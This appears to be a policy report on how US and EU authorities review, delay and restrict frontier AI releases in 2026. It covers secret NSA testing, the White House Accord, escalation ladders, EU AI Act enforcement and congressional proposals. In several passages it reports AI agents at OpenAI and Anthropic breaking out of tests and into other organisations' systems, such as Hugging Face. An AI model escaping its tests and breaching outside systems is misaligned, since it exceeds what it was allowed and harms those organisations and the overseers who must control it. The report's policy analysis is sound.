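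The public also never learned whether the NSA had designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model, what testers had found or what changed between June 26 and July 8. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards, or officials may have seen nothing go wrong. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

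The order doesn't explain the delay either. It provides for the government to see a model before partners do, and for the government and the developer to choose those partners together. It doesn't provide for officials to decide when the model may be released to the public.

### The unpublished August rules

On August 3 a White House official said the administration had completed the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

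The next day, officials went over the text with industry at the White House. Those present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the text. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The government has not published a list of participants.

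Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources familiar with these meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) or to Nolan.

| Question | What the sources described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| How long is the review? | Up to 30 days before release | How long reviews take in practice |
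| Which version? | One as close to launch-ready as possible | Whether a later change means a new review |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who decides if they disagree |
| Who can use the model meanwhile? | Limited numbers of employees, in a high-security environment with detailed logs | How far the limits apply to the developer's own staff |
| What about open models? | The framework leaves them out and doesn't restrict them after release | Whether a developer can volunteer one |

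The definition appears to have changed since June. The order based coverage on a measured level of hacking skill, while the August definition refers to national security risks in general. This could cover biological weapons risks, as Bearman wanted, but it could also let officials include almost any strong model that worried them.

Testing a launch-ready model produces results that apply to the product customers will receive, but it leaves the developer little time to fix problems before the planned launch. Limits on staff access could make fixes even harder. Nolan reads the reported terms as restricting the developer's own employees, which would help address the neglected danger of internal use. However, reviewers would have to exempt the engineers fixing the model, since they can't retrain a filter on it without access.

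Open models are exempt from review, which may help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Some of Nolan's sources worry instead that customers will prefer closed models because the government has examined them. Chinese developers fall outside the scheme in any case. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying of two leading Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

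The administration has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score well on them, and attackers could learn what the NSA considers most dangerous. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but not the definitions, the timetable or the process for disputing a result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replied to the White House: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

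People who usually disagree about regulation joined the criticism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews where the public could see and question them. By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The title refers to the commercial objection that a large company that has read the rules can design its next model and launch date around them, while a small one must guess.

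The White House had still not released the text by mid-October. Conner's list of open questions at that time included which models it covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests leading American models before release.

### The White House Accord

The administration's next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerned the companies' own controls. President Trump published it on September 29, when he hosted AI executives. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but Microsoft, which had reviewed the August framework, did not.

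The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). They also promised to bring in outside evaluators, have an independent board committee review progress, and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and praised the companies' self-policing.

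The signing followed months of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Duball notes that the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI had ignored security concerns that its staff raised months before the Hugging Face breach. A model can cause this kind of harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, a danger that the Accord addresses and the June order largely misses.

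The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3 its signatories met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, and agreed to the following deadlines, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
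|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

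The controls should ensure that models don't reach digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet all five deadlines and still know little about whether its controls work. It must hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The board committee need only "aim" to meet, and the minimum standards are internal, so a company with low standards can satisfy them easily.

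The deadlines do not make a launch depend on an audit either. The Accord brings outside auditors into the companies more than a year before Illinois law will require them, but Illinois can enforce its requirement.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start" and said more would follow.

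### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that these steps amount to a licensing system. He concedes that no single step creates one. But he argues that the government now sets the standard that powerful models must meet, helps decide who gets them early, and has decided when two companies could offer theirs to the public. He adds that, after the export controls on Anthropic, every developer knows what may happen if it says no to the government.

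The order sets no penalty for a company that refuses a review, and the company may lawfully launch its model immediately. The Fable case is weaker evidence of the consequences of refusal than it first appears, because Anthropic had cooperated with officials before the launch and then balked at withdrawing a model already on sale, not at having it tested. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Conner, since OpenAI publicly said it disliked the request and still complied within days.

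A developer also has less obvious reasons to comply. A source told Axios that the August framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". These companies also want federal contracts and a say in who becomes a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray says that a voluntary scheme tends to become the expected standard of care once most of an industry joins. If hospitals sued Kestrel's developer after an attack, their lawyers would ask why it had skipped a review that its rivals had accepted.

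The government has more influence over releases than legal power to control them. Under the order, it can test models that developers hand over and ask for a delay, but it needs another law to compel one. The order leaves agencies' existing powers untouched. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law when it restricted Fable, though lawyers dispute whether that law covers people who only use a model remotely. Conner's think tank calls the June restrictions a stark contradiction of section 3(c). The legal conflict is less clear, because that clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the Commerce Department wasn't using section 3. A standing licensing requirement would probably need a new act of Congress.

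Developers are in their weakest position when they want to appeal. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model would have to dispute a classified test, and Constantin notes that companies can't challenge the thresholds in public. If officials only ask for a delay, there may be no order for a judge to review. By contrast, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech could sue over the Fable restrictions because the Commerce Secretary had signed a letter.

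Outsiders have even less recourse. A bank left off the partner list can't find out why, even though a competitor on the list may be using the model to repair its own software. Conner gives the example of an administration quietly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. He has no evidence that this has happened, but argues that nobody would find out if it did, because the rules are secret.

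The phrase "de facto licensing" fits the release of GPT-5.6, which reached the public only after officials agreed, but it overstates how the whole system works. A licensing law would normally bind every developer it covered and make it illegal to launch without permission, whereas the US system exempts open models and developers can lawfully refuse. The best evidence for the claim also dates from June and July, before the framework existed.

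Yet a licensing law would usually give an applicant a published standard, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which OpenAI had in June. Conner accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when a president uses that power. An informal request can impose much of the burden of a licence without disclosure or court review.

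### The case for testing without a gate

Supporters of voluntary testing say it teaches agency officials skills, such as recognising an ordinary jailbreak, that they would lack if they examined their first model during a crisis. Jenny Marron, who directs the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, welcomed the June order for building the institutions the country needs to detect and recover from AI emergencies. Agencies can also protect people directly during the review period if they use the new model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get anything similar.

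The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government doesn't need coercive powers to test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI examine models before release since 2024, and other leading developers have since agreed to do so. The institute fears that officials who can block a model will refuse to approve it until they get political concessions, such as changes to answers they dislike. Officials have less leverage if they can't block a model. A voluntary system also lets developers release a model when reviewers run late, and developers may be more open with testers when a finding can't automatically block a launch.

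These benefits depend on the government having time and staff. Bearman warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods that companies allow them, and a testing period of "up to 30 days" could last only five. He adds that the classified tests have no apparent role for independent evaluators, who could share the work and keep their expertise if a later president scrapped the order. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who already hold security clearances, since hiring is too slow for an emergency. Funding is also uncertain, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets. The Service also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

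Because of secrecy, the NSA may become very good at judging models while state officials, courts and hospital security teams learn nothing from its work. The order gives CAISI, the civilian body with the most experience of such tests, only a supporting role, through its parent agency.

The argument also assumes that a company is free to decline, which a developer could reasonably doubt after June. If developers take part mainly out of fear, the government loses the openness that was supposed to make voluntary testing better than a licensing requirement.

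Even a skilled and trusted tester would eventually meet a developer that disagreed with a finding. Suppose NSA staff get past Kestrel's filter on day twelve and the developer thinks the danger is minor. Under the order, the developer may fix the filter, offer Kestrel only to partners, or launch as planned. If officials believe that patients will die, they can ask the developer again or use export controls, as they did in June.

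## How government could step in only when a developer fails to fix a risk

An escalation arrangement gives officials a fixed sequence of steps between asking a developer to wait and shutting down its model. Officials can move to a stronger step only if the developer fails to fix the flagged risk. Kestrel's developer could therefore work out on day one what would happen if its filter failed on day 20.

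Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI supervisors to work like bank supervisors, who respond to a concern with "first a question, then a warning, then an order". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the European Union's powers over AI developers as "designed to escalate in sequence". Neither approach makes a developer's failure to fix a risk a condition for every stronger measure, or settles who must prove what at each step.

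### From flag to suspension

The table shows one way to settle those details for a model that is close to release. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The developer or an outside tester | The specific danger, the test that revealed it and the limits of that test | The developer knows about a serious risk but doesn't report it |
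| Confirmation | Government testers, within three days | A repeat of the result, and the same task tried on models already on sale | The result doesn't repeat or adds no risk, so the case closes |
| Plan and deadline | The developer proposes; the agency accepts or amends | A repair, a date and a measurable pass mark | The developer offers no workable plan |
| Independent check | Testers whom the agency chooses | The agreed test, run on the version customers will get | The repaired model misses the pass mark |
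| Formal warning | A named official | The failed result in writing, and the restriction that will follow | A second repair fails, or the final deadline passes without one |
| Narrow restriction | Nobody; it starts automatically | The missed deadline or second failure | The danger stays serious despite the restriction, or the developer breaks it |
| Suspension | A senior official, subject to quick court review | Reasons why no narrower restriction is enough | The official can't satisfy the court, so the order ends |
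| Lifting | The agency, within two days of a pass | A pass on the original test | The agency misses its own deadline, so the order ends |

Kestrel's developer reports a jailbreak of the model on day one. By day four, government testers have reproduced it and found that no model on sale can match Kestrel. The agency accepts the developer's plan to retrain the filter by day 20 but picks the outside testers itself. The new filter has to withstand 200 hours of combined work, but the testers get past it after 70.

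On day 23 an official formally warns the developer that only vetted security teams may use Kestrel if the next filter, due by day 28, also fails. It fails, so the restriction starts and the public launch planned for day 30 doesn't happen. The company that makes the hospital software still gets access and can repair its product. On day 41 a third filter passes, and the agency lifts the restriction. A suspension would have needed further evidence, for example that criminals were reaching Kestrel through a partner's account.

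The restriction starts automatically, so the launch can't go ahead just because officials fail to act. This also makes bargaining harder, since no official can offer to overlook a failed test in return for a favour.

A developer that disputes a danger hasn't yet failed to fix it. It should make its argument at the confirmation stage, where testers can settle much of the disagreement by trying the same task on other models. Anthropic and the government instead argued about it by phone hours before the shutdown.

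### Responsive regulation

The theory behind this sequence comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start at the wide base with persuasion, and most cases are settled there. If persuasion fails, they move up to warning letters, then to civil and criminal penalties, then to suspending the company's licence, and finally to revoking it. They move back down when the company starts to cooperate.

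Regulators start with mild measures because they don't know whether a company is willing to fix a risk. Punishing a willing company wastes effort and causes resentment, while an unwilling one may ignore persuasion for years. The company's response to a mild measure helps to show whether it is willing. Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed this strategy, called tit for tat, from game theory. A player using it cooperates at first, retaliates against cheating and forgives an opponent who cooperates again.

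Mild measures work only if companies believe that severe ones will follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A regulator whose only power is a total shutdown can hardly threaten one over every modest flaw, so companies may ignore its complaints until it acts.

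A strong enforcement power may influence companies even before it takes effect. In the spring of 2026, the European Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos. Its spokesman said the Commission would ensure access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU got access in June after months of asking, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to agree.

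Frontier AI suits the theory in one respect, because the same few companies release new models every few months and deal with the same regulator each time. But tit for tat assumes that the regulator can withstand a developer's first betrayal and respond to it, and a single dangerous release could do enormous harm before the regulator could escalate.

### Vehicle recalls

Car safety is the most familiar working example. Under a United States law that dates from 1966, a carmaker that discovers a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. The agency can investigate, ask for a recall and, after giving the company a chance to respond, order one. It rarely has to order one because carmakers start most recalls themselves, partly to avoid bad publicity, fines and lawsuits.

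The agency also checks whether repairs work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot driving system. The following April, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, the agency opened an investigation into whether it was adequate. Regulators similarly need to check whether an AI developer's new filter works.

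Contested recalls can be slow. The agency began investigating ARC Automotive's airbag inflators in 2015 but did not ask the company to recall about 67 million of them until April 2023, and ARC refused. A similar arrangement for AI would be useless if its first few steps took eight years, so it needs fixed deadlines, which car law largely lacks.

A hosted model is easier to recall than a car, because the developer can change it for every user at once. But evidence of a defect is harder to collect. Defective cars cause separate crashes that each harm a few people, so regulators can look for a pattern before acting. A flaw in Kestrel's filter might produce no evidence until several hospitals lost their systems on the same day.

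### Articles 90 to 93 of the EU AI Act

The nearest existing law for AI is European. It lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, question the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and finally have it taken off the market. The Commission publishes the official text of these powers in *Article 90*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and Christoph explains Article 91.

| Article | Who acts | What they can do | When |
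|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent experts | Send the AI Office a "qualified alert" | The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level |
| 91 | The AI Office | Demand documents and information | It is checking whether a developer complies |
| 92 | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | The documents aren't enough, or the office is investigating a risk of large-scale harm |
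| 93 | The Commission | Request compliance, measures to reduce a risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission thinks it necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office can also act without an alert.

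The office may hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the developer about its tests and safeguards, before demanding access to a model and again before requesting measures. In the second dialogue, the developer can promise specific repairs. The Commission may then make the promises legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. For Kestrel, the binding promise would be to have a filter by day 20 that withstands 200 hours of testing.

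The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the repairs don't work, the developer breaks its promises, the developer supplied misleading information, or the model's risks have changed significantly. The measures under Article 93 are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

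The procedure gives evaluators unusually deep access. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, including the model's weights. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous twelve months.

These powers differ from a true escalation arrangement because the Commission can skip steps. The dialogues are optional, and Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to try repairs before requesting a recall. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban. By contrast, a developer facing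 a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The ability to skip steps helps in an emergency, but a developer that reports a danger can't be sure it will get the first chance to fix it.

### How the EU has used its powers

The powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office also opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It sent its first formal information requests on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

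The first hard case involves the AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and got into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In September a Commission spokesman had said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

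So far, enforcement has roughly followed the sequence Ayres and Braithwaite would advise, with a voluntary request, then a compulsory one and a public reminder of what could follow. But the enforcement described in these reports stops at requests for information. They mention no compulsory evaluation or recall, so the stronger measures remain largely untested.

The investigation may also fail on legal grounds. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office can act on a dangerous model once it is on the market but not on one that escapes from a laboratory beforehand.

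Staffing is another limit, because a small team can't closely check 30 repairs even if it can send 30 letters in a day. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

### Whether to wait or suspend

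Once testers confirm a danger, officials must decide whether people may use the model while the developer repairs it. Suppose that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. Suspending the model costs $10 million a day, counting lost business and the work that defenders can't do without it. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on any given day, *L* the loss from an attack and *C* the daily cost of suspension. If a suspension removes the whole danger, it is worth its cost when:

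*p* × *L* > *C*

If the daily chance is 0.01%, each day of waiting carries an expected loss of $1 million, so waiting is cheaper than suspending. At 1%, the expected loss is $100 million, so suspending is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 0.1%.

Officials often have a third option. Suppose they can block all requests about hospital software, which would cost $1 million a day and remove 80% of the danger. The table shows the expected daily cost of each option.

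| Daily chance of an attack | Wait | Restrict | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| 0.05% | $5 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $21 million | $10 million |

With these figures, a narrow restriction is the cheapest choice when the daily chance is between 0.0125% and 0.45%. Officials who can only wait or suspend will therefore overreact to some moderate dangers and do nothing about others.

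A suspension prevents less harm if attackers can use other models instead. If it removes only half the danger, the break-even chance doubles to 0.2%. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that several other models could do what Amazon had reported, so on that evidence the suspension removed very little danger.

The calculation also helps explain why developers and governments disagree. If Kestrel's developer expected to pay only a tenth of the damage from an attack but the full cost of a suspension, it would break even at 1%, ten times the figure for society. Between 0.1% and 1%, a developer minimising its own losses would keep the model running even though everyone else would be better off if it stopped. An official may have the opposite bias, because the public will blame her for a disaster but seldom for a needless suspension.

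### Uncertain estimates and permanent harm

Nobody will know the daily chance this exactly. Suppose it is 1% for a severe jailbreak and 0.01% for a minor one. When the untrained official from the earlier example raises an alarm, the jailbreak is severe about 8% of the time. The expected loss from waiting is then about $9.3 million a day, slightly less than the cost of suspending.

A specialist's opinion makes the choice much clearer. If the specialist agrees with the alarm, the chance that the jailbreak is severe rises to about 80%, and the expected loss to about $80 million a day. If the specialist disagrees, the chance falls to about 1% and the loss to about $2 million a day. Waiting and suspending cost nearly the same until the specialist reports, so officials lose little by taking a day to confirm the alarm first, provided the worst case is around $10 billion.

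Permanent harm weakens that condition. Compensation can't bring back a patient who died because a hospital lost its systems, so officials may reasonably value the loss at more than the repair bill. If they put it at $100 billion, the break-even chance falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. If they can't put an upper limit on the loss, the formula favours suspension at almost any probability, and they need to judge whether the catastrophe they fear is plausible enough to count.

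Officials can also learn more while a model is suspended. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people can undo only one of two choices and expect better information soon, that choice has extra value because it lets them change course once they know more. Officials can't undo an attack, but they can lift a suspension, although the developer may not win back every customer.

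This matters most for a model that nobody can recall after release. A daily chance of 0.01% adds up to about 31% over ten years, or an expected loss of about $3 billion. If ten more days of work before release would remove the danger, the delay would cost $100 million. It is therefore better to hold back an open-weight model, even though the same daily chance favoured waiting for a hosted one.

### Emergencies

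The sequence takes weeks, whereas a criminal who learns a jailbreak can use it within hours. No set of deadlines will remove this problem, so officials need an emergency power to go straight to a restriction or suspension.

The advocacy group ARI (2026) would let the government intervene when "an imminent threat outruns the standards in force", subject to prompt court review. Its design gives government a larger role than stepping in after a failed fix, because officials would examine every covered developer from the beginning. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a right to a fast appeal.

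The danger is that officials will call every case an emergency. The Cato Institute expects an AI regulator with discretion over releases to "punish politically disfavored companies", and an emergency power would give it the most discretion of all. Lawmakers can limit this by making the order expire after, say, three days unless officials show written evidence of three things:

- that the attack works
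- that the model adds to what attackers already have
- that no narrower restriction would stop it

In the example above, a mistaken three-day suspension would cost $30 million, which is tolerable if it happens occasionally but not if it happens every month.

### Disagreements over whether a fix worked

The developer and the testers may disagree about the same test result. Ziosi and colleagues have developers choose how to measure success at the planning stage, before anyone analyses a risk. In an escalation arrangement, this means writing down the pass mark before the developer starts fixing the risk. This prevents officials from demanding an unbreakable filter after the developer has built a good one, and the developer from arguing that a failed test was too hard.

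Even with a clear pass mark, a weak filter can pass by luck. Suppose skilled testers would get past Kestrel's new filter once every 200 hours on average. If their successes come at random, there is a 37% chance that they find nothing in a 200-hour test and the filter passes. In a 600-hour test, that chance falls to about 5%. Thirty testers could complete the longer test in 20 hours each, so the agency can make the test stricter without much delay if it has enough people.

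A filter may also block the reported jailbreak but not a slightly reworded version, so the test should cover variations the developer hasn't seen. If testers find a completely different jailbreak, officials should treat it as a new flag with its own deadline. Otherwise, the first case may never close.

Some results will still be unclear, so the rules should specify in advance who bears the burden of proof. Before release, it makes sense for the developer to bear it, because a short delay harms few people. After release, hospitals and security teams may depend on the model, so the government should have to justify withdrawing it.

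### Developers who set their own test

A developer that proposes its own test has an incentive to choose one it expects to pass, and European law leaves it plenty of room to do so. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticizes the AI Act for requiring companies to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much or how anyone will measure the reduction. The binding promises under Article 93 also start as offers from the developer.

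Letting companies check the safety of their own products can go badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after Boeing carried out safety checks on the regulator's behalf.

Under one proposal, an independent body would decide what counts as a completed review before the review begins, as medical researchers decide before a trial what will count as success. Developers would pay into a shared fund for the reviewers, so no reviewer would depend on the company whose model they were testing. In Kestrel's case, the developer could still suggest 200 hours of testing, but the agency could raise the figure to 600 and choose who does the testing.

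This doesn't make the agency fully independent. Its testers will need the developer's help to understand the model, and many of them will have worked for a developer or hope to. A determined company could also build its filter around the published test, which is another reason to keep some test cases secret.

### Decision records

Each step depends on somebody's judgement, and outsiders usually can't find out whose. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI companies write a record of every consequential decision before acting on it. Each record would cover five points:

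- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
- who made the decision
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it
- what happened afterwards

An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that included the decision-maker's name and whether anyone had challenged the decision, but not the challenger's name. Suppose an engineer at Kestrel's developer warned that 200 hours of testing was too short, and Ruth Hallam approved the launch anyway. The public would learn that Hallam had overridden a warning, but only the supervisor would see the engineer's name, so that the company couldn't punish the engineer.

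The challenge has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. If the company adds the objection to the record afterwards, readers can tell that someone disagreed, but not that the objection could have affected the decision.

The supervisor would be a team inside the company with the same access as employees. It would take an unresolved concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each stage. It could also stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The proposal starts with voluntary publication, then moves to contracts and eventually to law. It acknowledges that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that a company facing a costly stop might withdraw.

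Government needs to keep such records as much as developers do. Under the proposal, the supervisor would record its own decisions not to act, since a regulator can fail by doing nothing. A record of the June suspension would have included the names of the officials who judged Anthropic's first repair inadequate and their reasons. The public version would have left out any classified evidence.

Naming the people responsible for decisions can make them too cautious. A surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients, and an official can protect her reputation by suspending every model that anyone complains about. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision by the information available at the time and by how the decision-maker responded to warnings, even if it turned out badly. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an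 interest in its adoption.

A company could also keep perfect records of objections and ignore them all. The proposal's best safeguard against this is to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. If Kestrel's developer recorded forty serious objections in a year and changed none of its decisions, the supervisor would know to start by asking why.

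## Proposals for who may block a release

An escalation arrangement works only if someone at the end of it can lawfully stop a release. By December 2026 Congress had not decided who that should be, although AI companies, think tanks and members of both parties had made proposals. Nearly all the proposals would have someone outside the company test the most capable models. They differ over what happens when the tester thinks a model is dangerous and the company doesn't.

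### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. On July 23 they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is based on one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. BillTrack50 lists two more Republican sponsors, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill, H.R. 9925, still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

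Three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be.

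Other members wanted to move faster. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

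### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The plan would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

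The law would also give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could launch without penalty. This rule prevents the agency's delays from blocking a release, but it also lets Congress disable the requirement by underfunding CAISI. The requirement wouldn't take effect until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint sets no date for that.

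A developer that launched against CAISI's published advice would still take a risk. Its customers would know about the warning, and people it harmed could use the warning in court, since the blueprint rejects blanket liability protection. But a company in a close race might accept that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, adds that most of what the plan needs to work doesn't exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

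OpenAI's position had shifted by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI would itself stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, but he didn't say who could make a company stop if it disagreed. OpenAI's second blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, followed in October and promised proposals on "pacing the frontier" soon. Neither document withdraws the June position that CAISI should not block releases.

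### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, responded to OpenAI's blueprint eight days later with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, two days before the government forced Fable 5 offline. He argued that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. He had previously supported only transparency laws because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. Mythos Preview's hacking ability persuaded him that at least some of those dangers were now clear.

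His essay came with a detailed plan. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would have developers assess four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Independent evaluators would then check the assessments. Anthropic offers several designs for enforcement, and in the main one an agency could act if it found any of these failures:

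- the developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that remains despite the safeguards

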